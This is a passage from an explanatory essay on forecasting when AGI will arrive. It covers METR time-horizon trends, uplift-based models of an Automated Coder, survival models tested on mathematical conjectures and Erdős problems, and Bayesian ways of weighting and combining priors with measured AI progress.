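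Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

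METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some public evidence that newer models help researchers more. In this pilot experiment, researchers had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster research as a whole has become.

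A forecaster who adjusts the 3.6-month doubling time for AI's help with research risks counting the same acceleration twice. Researchers built the measured models with AI help, so the doubling time already includes some of its effect. Only further acceleration would shorten the doubling time.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built this feedback into a simulation. Its central quantity is effective computation. As effective computation grows, AI systems get better at coding and later at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both improvements speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which raises effective computation further.

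The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. The last relevant milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Davidson's definition of AGI but has no price condition.

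The original version used METR's time horizon to set the effective computation needed for an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift because they have a better idea of what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder.

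They also describe a simpler version with three inputs. Suppose that engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the starting point is August 2026, the forecast date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

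The result depends heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of it vary widely. A survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029.

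In August 2026 the three forecasters published dates by which they gave the Automated Coder a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. We can use these dates to calculate the average yearly hazard in each period.

| Forecaster | From August 2026 to the 10% date | From the 10% date to the 50% date | From the 50% date to the 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 22% (to January 2027) | 51% (to November 2027) | 49% (to April 2030) |
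| Halstead | 22% (to January 2027) | 25% (to January 2029) | 7% (to January 2050) |
| Lifland | 12% (to June 2027) | 20% (to January 2030) | 4% (to October 2070) |

All three hazard rates rise and then fall. The fall is small for Kokotajlo, who was confident the milestone was near, and large for Lifland, who thought it could be decades away.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the assessment implied progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, an effect that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies and governments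 don't deliberately slow down.

The 2027 date came from several methods. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Of the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, half reached the milestone by February 2027.

The last method is the weakest, because it relies on a model that had just failed to predict the acceleration. The histories it keeps had very low probability under the model, and they may match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues look for errors in the model but reach no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but several of them also draw on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

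METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from earlier in the year, gave a later date using 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It criticises the larger model for being too sensitive to the parameter that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The newer methods based on uplift and revenue reduce this sensitivity, but the simpler model's forecast predates the evidence of acceleration.

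### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update included tasks that needed judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

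Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on work that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard for an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

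If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would push the forecast back by 18 months at the current pace but wouldn't invalidate it. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, a forecaster should use the slower growth rate, which would push the forecast back by far more than 18 months. The forecast needs to be based on growth on real work, though four months of data from one company can't settle the question.

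### Choosing the threshold

Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. METR (2026) notes that its longest tasks are all self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration, so it is unclear what an AI with a three-year horizon could do. Different ways of extending the task set could also produce quite different trends. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon necessarily corresponds even to an Automated Coder.

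Forecasters' estimates of the threshold also change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, this brought the forecast date about six months nearer. The change is legitimate because he kept the milestone's definition and revised his estimate of what it requires. But progress therefore brought his forecast forward twice, by raising measured ability and by lowering the estimated threshold.

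The threshold can also be too high. An AI with a modest horizon might still automate long projects if it could divide them into short pieces and check each one. The worked example allows for this by using a range of thresholds from one working year to a hundred, although the choice of range is a judgement.

### If the trend bends

Exponential growth eventually stops, and the first part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. METR sees no slowdown in its data and argues that fitting an S-shaped curve now would be pointless, because small differences in the data could move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

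Someone who expects a slowdown therefore needs a reason from outside the trend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used little of their computing power, but the article predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once it used a sizeable share. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. Slower growth in computing power around the end of the decade could also cause one.

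A slowdown would have a moderate effect if it came late. In the first column of the worked example, if the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to 196 days at the end of 2028, the halfway date moves by about seven months, from September 2029 to March 2030. If growth instead stopped completely at the end of 2028, the chance that AGI had already arrived would be 26%, and the hazard would be zero from then on.

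## Testing the models on mathematical conjectures

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but the same formulas apply to other kinds of milestones, some of which offer many examples to test them on. Mathematical conjectures, which are statements proposed but not yet proved or disproved, are among the best available. Many have a known starting date, because they first appeared in a paper or letter, and a proof or counterexample settles them. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

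Some outcomes still need judgement. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, wrote in a Lean community chat that whether a problem counts as solved is often partly "a matter of taste". For example, a proof may cover all large numbers and leave a finite calculation that nobody has done. But deciding whether a problem is solved is much easier than deciding whether a system is AGI.

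### A half-life of 117 years

The simplest way to estimate how long conjectures take to solve is to look at how long the solved ones took. In 2010 *New Scientist* did this with 18 solved problems and gave the P versus NP problem about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) Readers objected that the sample left out all the conjectures that were still open, which tend to take longer to solve.

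A Kaplan–Meier curve uses both solved and open conjectures. It follows each conjecture from the year it was posed until it was solved or, if it is still open, until today. At each age when a solution occurs, the analyst calculates what fraction of the conjectures still under observation remain unsolved. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age gives the share still unsolved at that age.

Suppose there are four conjectures. One was solved after 20 years and another after 80, and the other two are still open at ages 50 and 150. Three of the four lasted more than 20 years. Of those three, only two have reached age 80, because one is still only 50 years old. One of those two lasted more than 80 years. The estimated share lasting more than 80 years is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%.

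AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the Kaplan–Meier curve. The implied hazard is ln 2/117, or 0.59% a year, which is the 1/170 that Davidson used for one of his reference classes.

Laplace's rule fits this curve poorly at the start of a search. With yearly trials, it implies that only 1% of conjectures stay open for more than 99 years, while the figure is 56% on the AI Impacts curve. Some of that gap comes from selection, since conjectures resolved within a month rarely get an encyclopedia article. Bergal also warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, which would make the estimated half-life too short. But hard conjectures may become notable for their difficulty,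 which would make the estimate too long for conjectures in general.

A constant hazard is surprising because the conjectures vary so much in difficulty that their yearly success rate should fall, as it did for the 1,000 imaginary projects. The rate may have stayed level because the easiest conjectures never made the list, or because growth in mathematics raised the chance of solving each remaining one.

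Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to separate such effects using 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. A constant rate of proof of 1% a year described most of the data, but three other distributions fitted about as well. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the rate of world population growth. They thought that growth in the number of mathematicians hid the true distribution of waiting times, and they judged the process too non-stationary to support a meaningful conclusion.

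They nevertheless gave a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. A constant 1% chance a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, so their figure seems to be the chance as judged in 1971. By 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was about 11%. Davidson's comparison of distributions contained the same kind of slip.

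### Sempere's forward test

A forward test fixes the list of conjectures before the outcomes are known, which avoids some of the biases in historical lists. Sempere (2023) took 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia, recorded roughly when each was posed, and used Laplace's rule to forecast how many would be solved within three, five and ten years of November 2022. The averages for Laplace's rule in this table come from the simulation totals in Sempere's code.

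| Date of check | Laplace's rule, average | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Constant 117-year half-life, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 3.6 |
| November 2027 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 6.0 |
| November 2032 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 11.8 |

Laplace's rule predicts about three times as many solutions because it gives young conjectures a high annual chance of being solved. A conjecture that has been open for 20 years has a 1/22 (4.5%) chance of being solved in the next year under Laplace's rule, compared with 0.6% under the constant half-life. The two models agree for a conjecture about 167 years old. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, so at the end of 2025 both models gave it a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026.

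The three-year check could have separated the models fairly well, since the constant half-life gives a 90% range of about 1 to 7 solutions. Sempere appears not to have published the result. News reports confirm solutions to at least three conjectures that probably belong to the 206, because they have long had their own Wikipedia articles: the Jacobian conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. All three were solved between July and November 2026, after the three-year date. This count is a minimum that leaves out less publicised results and everything mathematicians solved between late 2022 and late 2025, so it isn't evidence for either model.

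The five-year check will be harder to interpret, because Laplace's rule could pass it as a result of a change that the rule doesn't model. Suppose the constant half-life was right until November 2025, and AI then roughly tripled the hazard. The total by November 2027 would be about 11, the bottom of the range for Laplace's rule. If the hazard instead rose to six times its old level, the total would be about 17, almost exactly the rule's average.

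### Counting solved Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. By 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open (Sawhney and Sellke 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*). At a rate of 0.6% a year, mathematicians should solve about four of the open problems in a year.

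The monthly figures in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, compiled from the site's database, show 171 changes to "resolved" between October 2025 and September 2026. That is more than forty times the prediction, but a poor measure of how much the hazard rose, because a change of status may only mean that someone found a solution in an old paper.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems on the Erdős Problems website changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year. That was far above four a year, even though AI contributed little to research mathematics at the time. The website had drawn attention to forgotten problems and brought old solutions to light. The later figure is only about two and a half times as high, and because the list had grown, the rate per open problem rose by less.

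AI first sped up the search for published solutions. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem that looked too easy to be open, and it pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that by February 2026 AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases an AI model had produced an original proof with little human help.

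Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind team, in a January 2026 project, used the company's Gemini model to evaluate 700 conjectures marked open, solved four of them, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced what they thought was the first Erdős problem solved autonomously by AI, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. Their next attempt, on a problem about divisibility, held up.

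No source gives a clean yearly count of new proofs, but two sources provide a minimum. Quanta Magazine and Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* together identify 14 problems by number that AI has solved or helped to solve since October 2025 and for which nobody has reported an earlier solution.

| Erdős problems | Number in about a year | Prediction at 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to "resolved", October 2025 to September 2026 | 171 | 4 |
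| New AI solutions identified by number | at least 14 | 4 |

If solutions arrived independently at the old rate, the probability of 14 or more in a year would be below 1 in 10,000. The true number is probably well above 14, since that count leaves out DeepMind's four solutions from January and all less prominent ones. However, the 0.6% rate may never have been right for these problems, because AI Impacts measured famous conjectures and many Erdős problems were obscure.

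### Neglected problems and famous ones

For an obscure problem, decades without a solution may mean only that nobody was trying. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were forgotten until his website popularised them, and had solutions that slightly modified well-known techniques. The number of years such a problem has been open is a poor measure of how often people have tried to solve it. A problem may have had one serious attempt in forty years and then several in one weekend, so its yearly hazard can jump even if the chance of success per attempt stays the same.

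AI has made it cheap to attempt open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a DeepMind agent autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. That is 2.5% in one evaluation, which would have taken just over four years at the old rate. Adamczewski and Bloom later found that the nine were formal statements covering seven problems. Some statements were parts or variants of a problem, so the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven.

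Famous problems are a better test of whether the hazard rose for a given amount of effort, because people had been trying to solve them all along. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five high-calibre Erdős problems by August 2026. The best known is the 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May.

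Bloom then chose 68 conjectures that he considered the most difficult and interesting of those still open, and the research group Epoch AI tested five AI models on them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Astra resolved five with further attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of these dated from 1931, and Erdős had called it perhaps his first serious problem.

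At a rate of 0.6% a year, mathematicians should solve about 0.4 conjectures out of 68 in a year. With Bloom's three to five earlier cases included, AI solved eight to ten of about 72 famous problems in roughly a year, more than twenty times the predicted number. The multiple is approximate because Bloom chose the 68 in advance but judged the earlier cases after AI had solved them.

The repeated attempts also show how much the conjectures vary in difficulty for Astra. It succeeded in 14 of 20 completed attempts on the five conjectures it ever solved, including six out of six on one. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. A new model may therefore solve the problems within its reach quickly and then stall until a better model appears. The monthly counts of Erdős problems also vary, with 28 changes in January, 3 in June and 14 in September, though old solutions and delays in updating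 the site also affect the counts.

Published successes alone can't give a success rate. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. They found 717 records of named open problems in papers where AI had contributed to the mathematics, with 510 described as fully resolved. That 71% is not the chance that AI solves an open problem, because mathematicians rarely write papers about failed attempts. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the pattern as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures".

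The survey is more useful for showing how fast mathematicians adopted the new tools. The share of papers in which AI made a substantive contribution rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Wider use could keep raising the hazard for open problems for a while, even if the models stopped improving.

### From "no closer" to a proof in three months

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Jin and colleagues record that it raised the proportion of these zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the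 hypothesis no closer to being solved than a week before.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

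Under a succession rule, the failed attempt in August would have slightly lowered the estimated probability of success in November. The rule has no input for the progress on the related problem, which in hindsight was the more informative part of the result.

Forecasters couldn't have used the 117-year half-life to anticipate a sudden change in 2026 either, because AI Impacts' data ended in 2020. Even with newer data, a Kaplan–Meier curve would have obscured the change because it sorts solutions by the age of the conjecture. The change would reach some conjectures when they are five years old and others when they are 167, so the extra solutions would be spread along the whole curve. More centuries of data from before 2025 would have made the estimate of 0.6% more precise without making it a better forecast for 2026.

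Other evidence gave some warning. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. By April 2026 a small prediction market, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, put the chance that AI would solve one before 2027 at 29%. But people following the field closely could still be badly wrong about the pace. In February, Scientific American had written that AI was far from being able to solve major open problems.

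A forecaster can allow for a change like this before it happens. Suppose the hazard for each conjecture is 0.6% a year, but every year there is a 2% chance that a new tool permanently raises it tenfold for all of them. The chance that a given conjecture is resolved within ten years is then 9.8%, compared with 5.8% if the hazard could not change. The forecaster can't get the 2% or the factor of ten from the record of conjectures, and has to estimate them from knowledge about the tools.

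### One cause, many solutions

The possibility of a shared cause affects a forecast's range even more than its average. Sempere's simulation draws each conjecture's outcome independently, so random variation mostly cancels out over 206 conjectures and the 90% ranges are narrow. In the example with a new tool, the average number solved in ten years is about 20, but a narrow range around 20 would miss both the low and the high outcomes. There is an 82% chance that no such tool arrives, in which case the number is probably close to 12. If the tool arrives at the very start, the number is about 93.

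The same reasoning limits what we can infer from the solutions of 2026. If conjectures were solved independently at a rate of 0.6% a year, there would be about a 1 in 2,000 chance of at least two of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems being solved in one year. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were both solved in 2026. This is strong evidence against the old model, but the two solutions don't separately confirm a new rate, because both depended on the recent improvement in AI models. Jin and colleagues found that OpenAI's systems appeared most often in their papers, followed by Anthropic's. Hundreds of results may therefore be evidence about only a handful of model releases.

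Some causes were specific to one problem. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman of Princeton calls the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the Navier–Stokes story. They developed the strategy that the AI systems relied on, and by 2023 they had used it on a simpler version of a related problem. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find the missing step. The hazard for this problem had probably been rising for several years before the agents started.

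### How far the comparison carries over to AGI

These results refute the argument that AGI will arrive late because seventy years of failure show its yearly chance to be low, and that chance will stay low. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 166 years at the start of 2026, but that record was no obstacle once the means of working on it changed.

These results don't show that the hazard for AGI has risen by a similar factor. Part of the jump for Erdős problems came from new attention to neglected questions and from solutions found in old papers, and neither applies to AGI. The famous conjectures are more like AGI in this respect, but Lean can immediately check whether a proof is correct, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas without a human judge. No such check exists for AGI, and AI systems do worse on work whose quality a computer can't test.

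Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark tests only the ability to solve problems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Building AGI requires both, as well as computing power and long training runs that a clever argument can't replace.

Work on the conjectures also benefited from a tool that came from another field. AI researchers would have to improve their own tools, and METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that they have begun to do so, with a speed-up of about a factor of two on well-specified tasks. This is far below the factor of twenty for famous Erdős problems. The two figures measure different things, but the smaller one comes from the field that is trying to build AGI, so a forecaster should give it more weight.

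## Combining the models into one forecast

The models described so far give chances of AGI by the end of 2036 ranging from less than 1%, with a very low starting probability, to 69%, in the time-horizon example. A forecaster who doesn't know which model is right can take a weighted average of these chances, but the weights have to change as evidence comes in.

### Weights that depend on the record

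The forecaster gives each model an initial weight according to how plausible it would have been in 1956. They then multiply each weight by the probability that the model gave to no AGI so far, and rescale the weights to add up to one. If model i starts with weight wᵢ and gave T years without AGI a probability of Sᵢ(T), its new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,S_i(T)}{\sum_j w_j\,S_j(T)}.$$

Under Laplace's rule, the probability of seventy years without AGI was 1/71, or 1.4%. Under the rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, it was 299/369, or 81%. If the two models start with equal weights, their weights at the end of 2026 are about 2% and 98%. They give probabilities of 12.3% and 2.6% for AGI in the next ten years, so the combined forecast is 2.8%. If the weights were kept equal, it would be 7.5%.

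This may look like counting the failures twice, because each rule already lowers its own estimate after a failure. But the combined forecaster has a single survival curve, the average of the two, and the chance of ten more years without AGI is the ratio of its values at 80 and 70 years:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{81}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{299}{379}}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{71}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{299}{369}} = 0.972.$$

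That again leaves a 2.8% chance of AGI, with each failure counted once.

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but changed his mind after working through an example with a red button. Suppose the button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and both possibilities are equally likely. Someone who keeps the weights fixed at 50% each gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, and three silent presses in a row a 42% chance. But they also give a 50% chance to the button never making a sound, so three silent presses must have at least a 50% chance.

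### Start dates and impossibility

A model loses weight only for the failures it counts, so one with a late start time loses little. The table combines the 1/300 rule, counted from 1956, with versions of Laplace's rule that start later. The two models in each pair begin with equal weight.

| Start time for Laplace's rule | Probability it gave to no AGI by the end of 2026 | Its weight now | Combined forecast for the next ten years |
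|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1.4% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 4% | 3.7% |
| 2016 | 9.1% | 10% | 7.2% |

The version that starts in 2016 assumes it was already certain in 1956 that the next sixty years of attempts would fail. That is reasonable for someone who would have said in 1956 that AGI needed far more computing power than anyone would have before 2016. Someone who picks 2016 with hindsight should give this version only the weight it would have had in 1956, when 2016 was one of many possible start dates. Including it with an initial weight of 5% raises the combined forecast only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

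Failure is certain if AGI is impossible, so that hypothesis gains weight with each failure. If its weight starts at 20%, it reaches 24% by the end of 2026 when the alternative is the 1/300 rule, and 95% when the alternative is Laplace's rule.

As a result, a higher first-trial probability can produce a lower forecast. When Davidson initially assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible, his forecast for AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 3.2% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 7.9% with 1/50, and 5.9% with 1/10. He thinks the initial probability of impossibility should be fairly small, partly because humans show that general intelligence can exist.

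### Davidson's overall forecast

Davidson combined his own models in this way, with three sets of inputs:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start time | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20%) or 2000 (80%) |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
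| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest spending on one training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition, and considers the low and high cases quite extreme because each uses cautious or aggressive values for several inputs at once. The reweighting hardly changes the central forecast. Weighting his central forecasts for the three clocks (4%, 8% and 15%) equally, with the remaining 10% of the weight on zero, also gives about 8%.

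Davidson recognised in 2021 that the state of AI research might rule out AGI for the next five years, so he also calculated the forecast assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025. This lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. That assumption has since proved correct under his definition, so 4.6% is now the better summary of his model. But it relies on his 2021 projections of research inputs, and computing power has grown much faster than he projected.

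### How published forecasts compare

In a review of forecasts available in late 2022, Epoch AI separated outside-view models, which rely on broad historical rates, from inside-view models, which describe a process that could lead to AGI. Some of the figures are interpolations.

| Model | Type | AGI or similar by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed, judged from brains and evolution | Inside view | 47% | 2052 |
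| Detailed simulation of a human brain | Inside view | 25% | 2064 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Outside view | 11% | After 2100 |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | Outside view | 8% | After 2100 |
| Rate of major insights in AI | Outside view | 8% | After 3000 |

Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to the outside-view models' long tails, which put substantial probability on AGI arriving centuries from now. If AGI does take that long, it will probably be because it needs breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. Epoch AI's staff gave half their weight to the first model in the table and 28% to Davidson's, and the weighted average had a median of 2089. Forecasts based on judgement had earlier medians, from 2039 to 2060.

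The main forecasts of 2026 are mostly earlier than those, but they still disagree by decades:

| Source and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030, with a middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | More than 50% by 2035 |
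| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

A survey of AI experts gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that a median date implies gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

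Differences in definition explain part of the disagreement. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for a "weakly general" AI system is September 2027, three years before the median for general AI. Timing also matters, because the expert survey closed in May, before the autumn's advances. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured 3.1 hours while the survey was open.

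The dates have also moved a lot. The Metaculus median for general AI was 2039 in October 2022. By late October 2025, the median for Anthony's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was June 2033, and a year later it was 2030. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks individual forecasters who use similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues report, for example, that his median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any revision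 they can predict.

A forecaster can weight other people's forecasts by those people's track records, just as they weight models. Todd (2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054, but AI solved such a problem in 2026.

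This record is a reason to give more weight to forecasters who expected fast progress, but only a limited reason when forecasting AGI, because many of the scored questions concerned mathematics, coding and other work that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Todd also wrote the 80,000 Hours article, so its forecast and this assessment aren't independent.

### Updating a prior on measured progress

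A forecaster can update a semi-informative prior using measurements of what AI systems can do today. For each future period, the forecaster estimates how likely those measurements would be if AGI were to arrive then, and multiplies that likelihood by the prior probability of arrival in that period. The forecaster then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The table does this for the 1/300 rule. The evidence is that AI systems in 2026 can complete software tasks that take a person a week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months. The relative likelihoods are illustrative. They assume that such results are 40 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as they are if it is more than a century away.

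| When AGI arrives | Chance before the evidence | Relative likelihood of the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 2.6% | 40 | 40% |
| 2037–2056 | 4.9% | 10 | 19% |
| 2057–2126 | 13.8% | 2 | 11% |
| Later or never | 78.7% | 1 | 30% |

With the same likelihoods, the forecast from Laplace's rule for the next ten years rises from 12.3% to 64%. The two priors differed by almost a factor of five, and the evidence reduces that to a factor of 1.6.

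Averaging the prior with a trend forecast instead of following these steps has no good justification. The average of 2.6% and 69% is 36%, while averaging the odds geometrically, another common method, gives 20%. The prior leaves out the measurements, so it isn't a rival interpretation of them. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and a positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to 50%. A doctor who averaged the two figures and reported 25.5% would discard much of what the test showed.

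A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and count evidence twice. Fast growth in computing power raises a prior that counts trials in computing power, and it also helps to lengthen the tasks AI can do. Someone who starts from that prior should update only on how much the tasks have lengthened beyond what the growth in computing power predicts. Davidson suggests moving a prior towards expert surveys to the extent that one trusts them, but the experts have seen the benchmark results too, so a forecaster who updates on both the benchmarks and the surveys counts some evidence twice.

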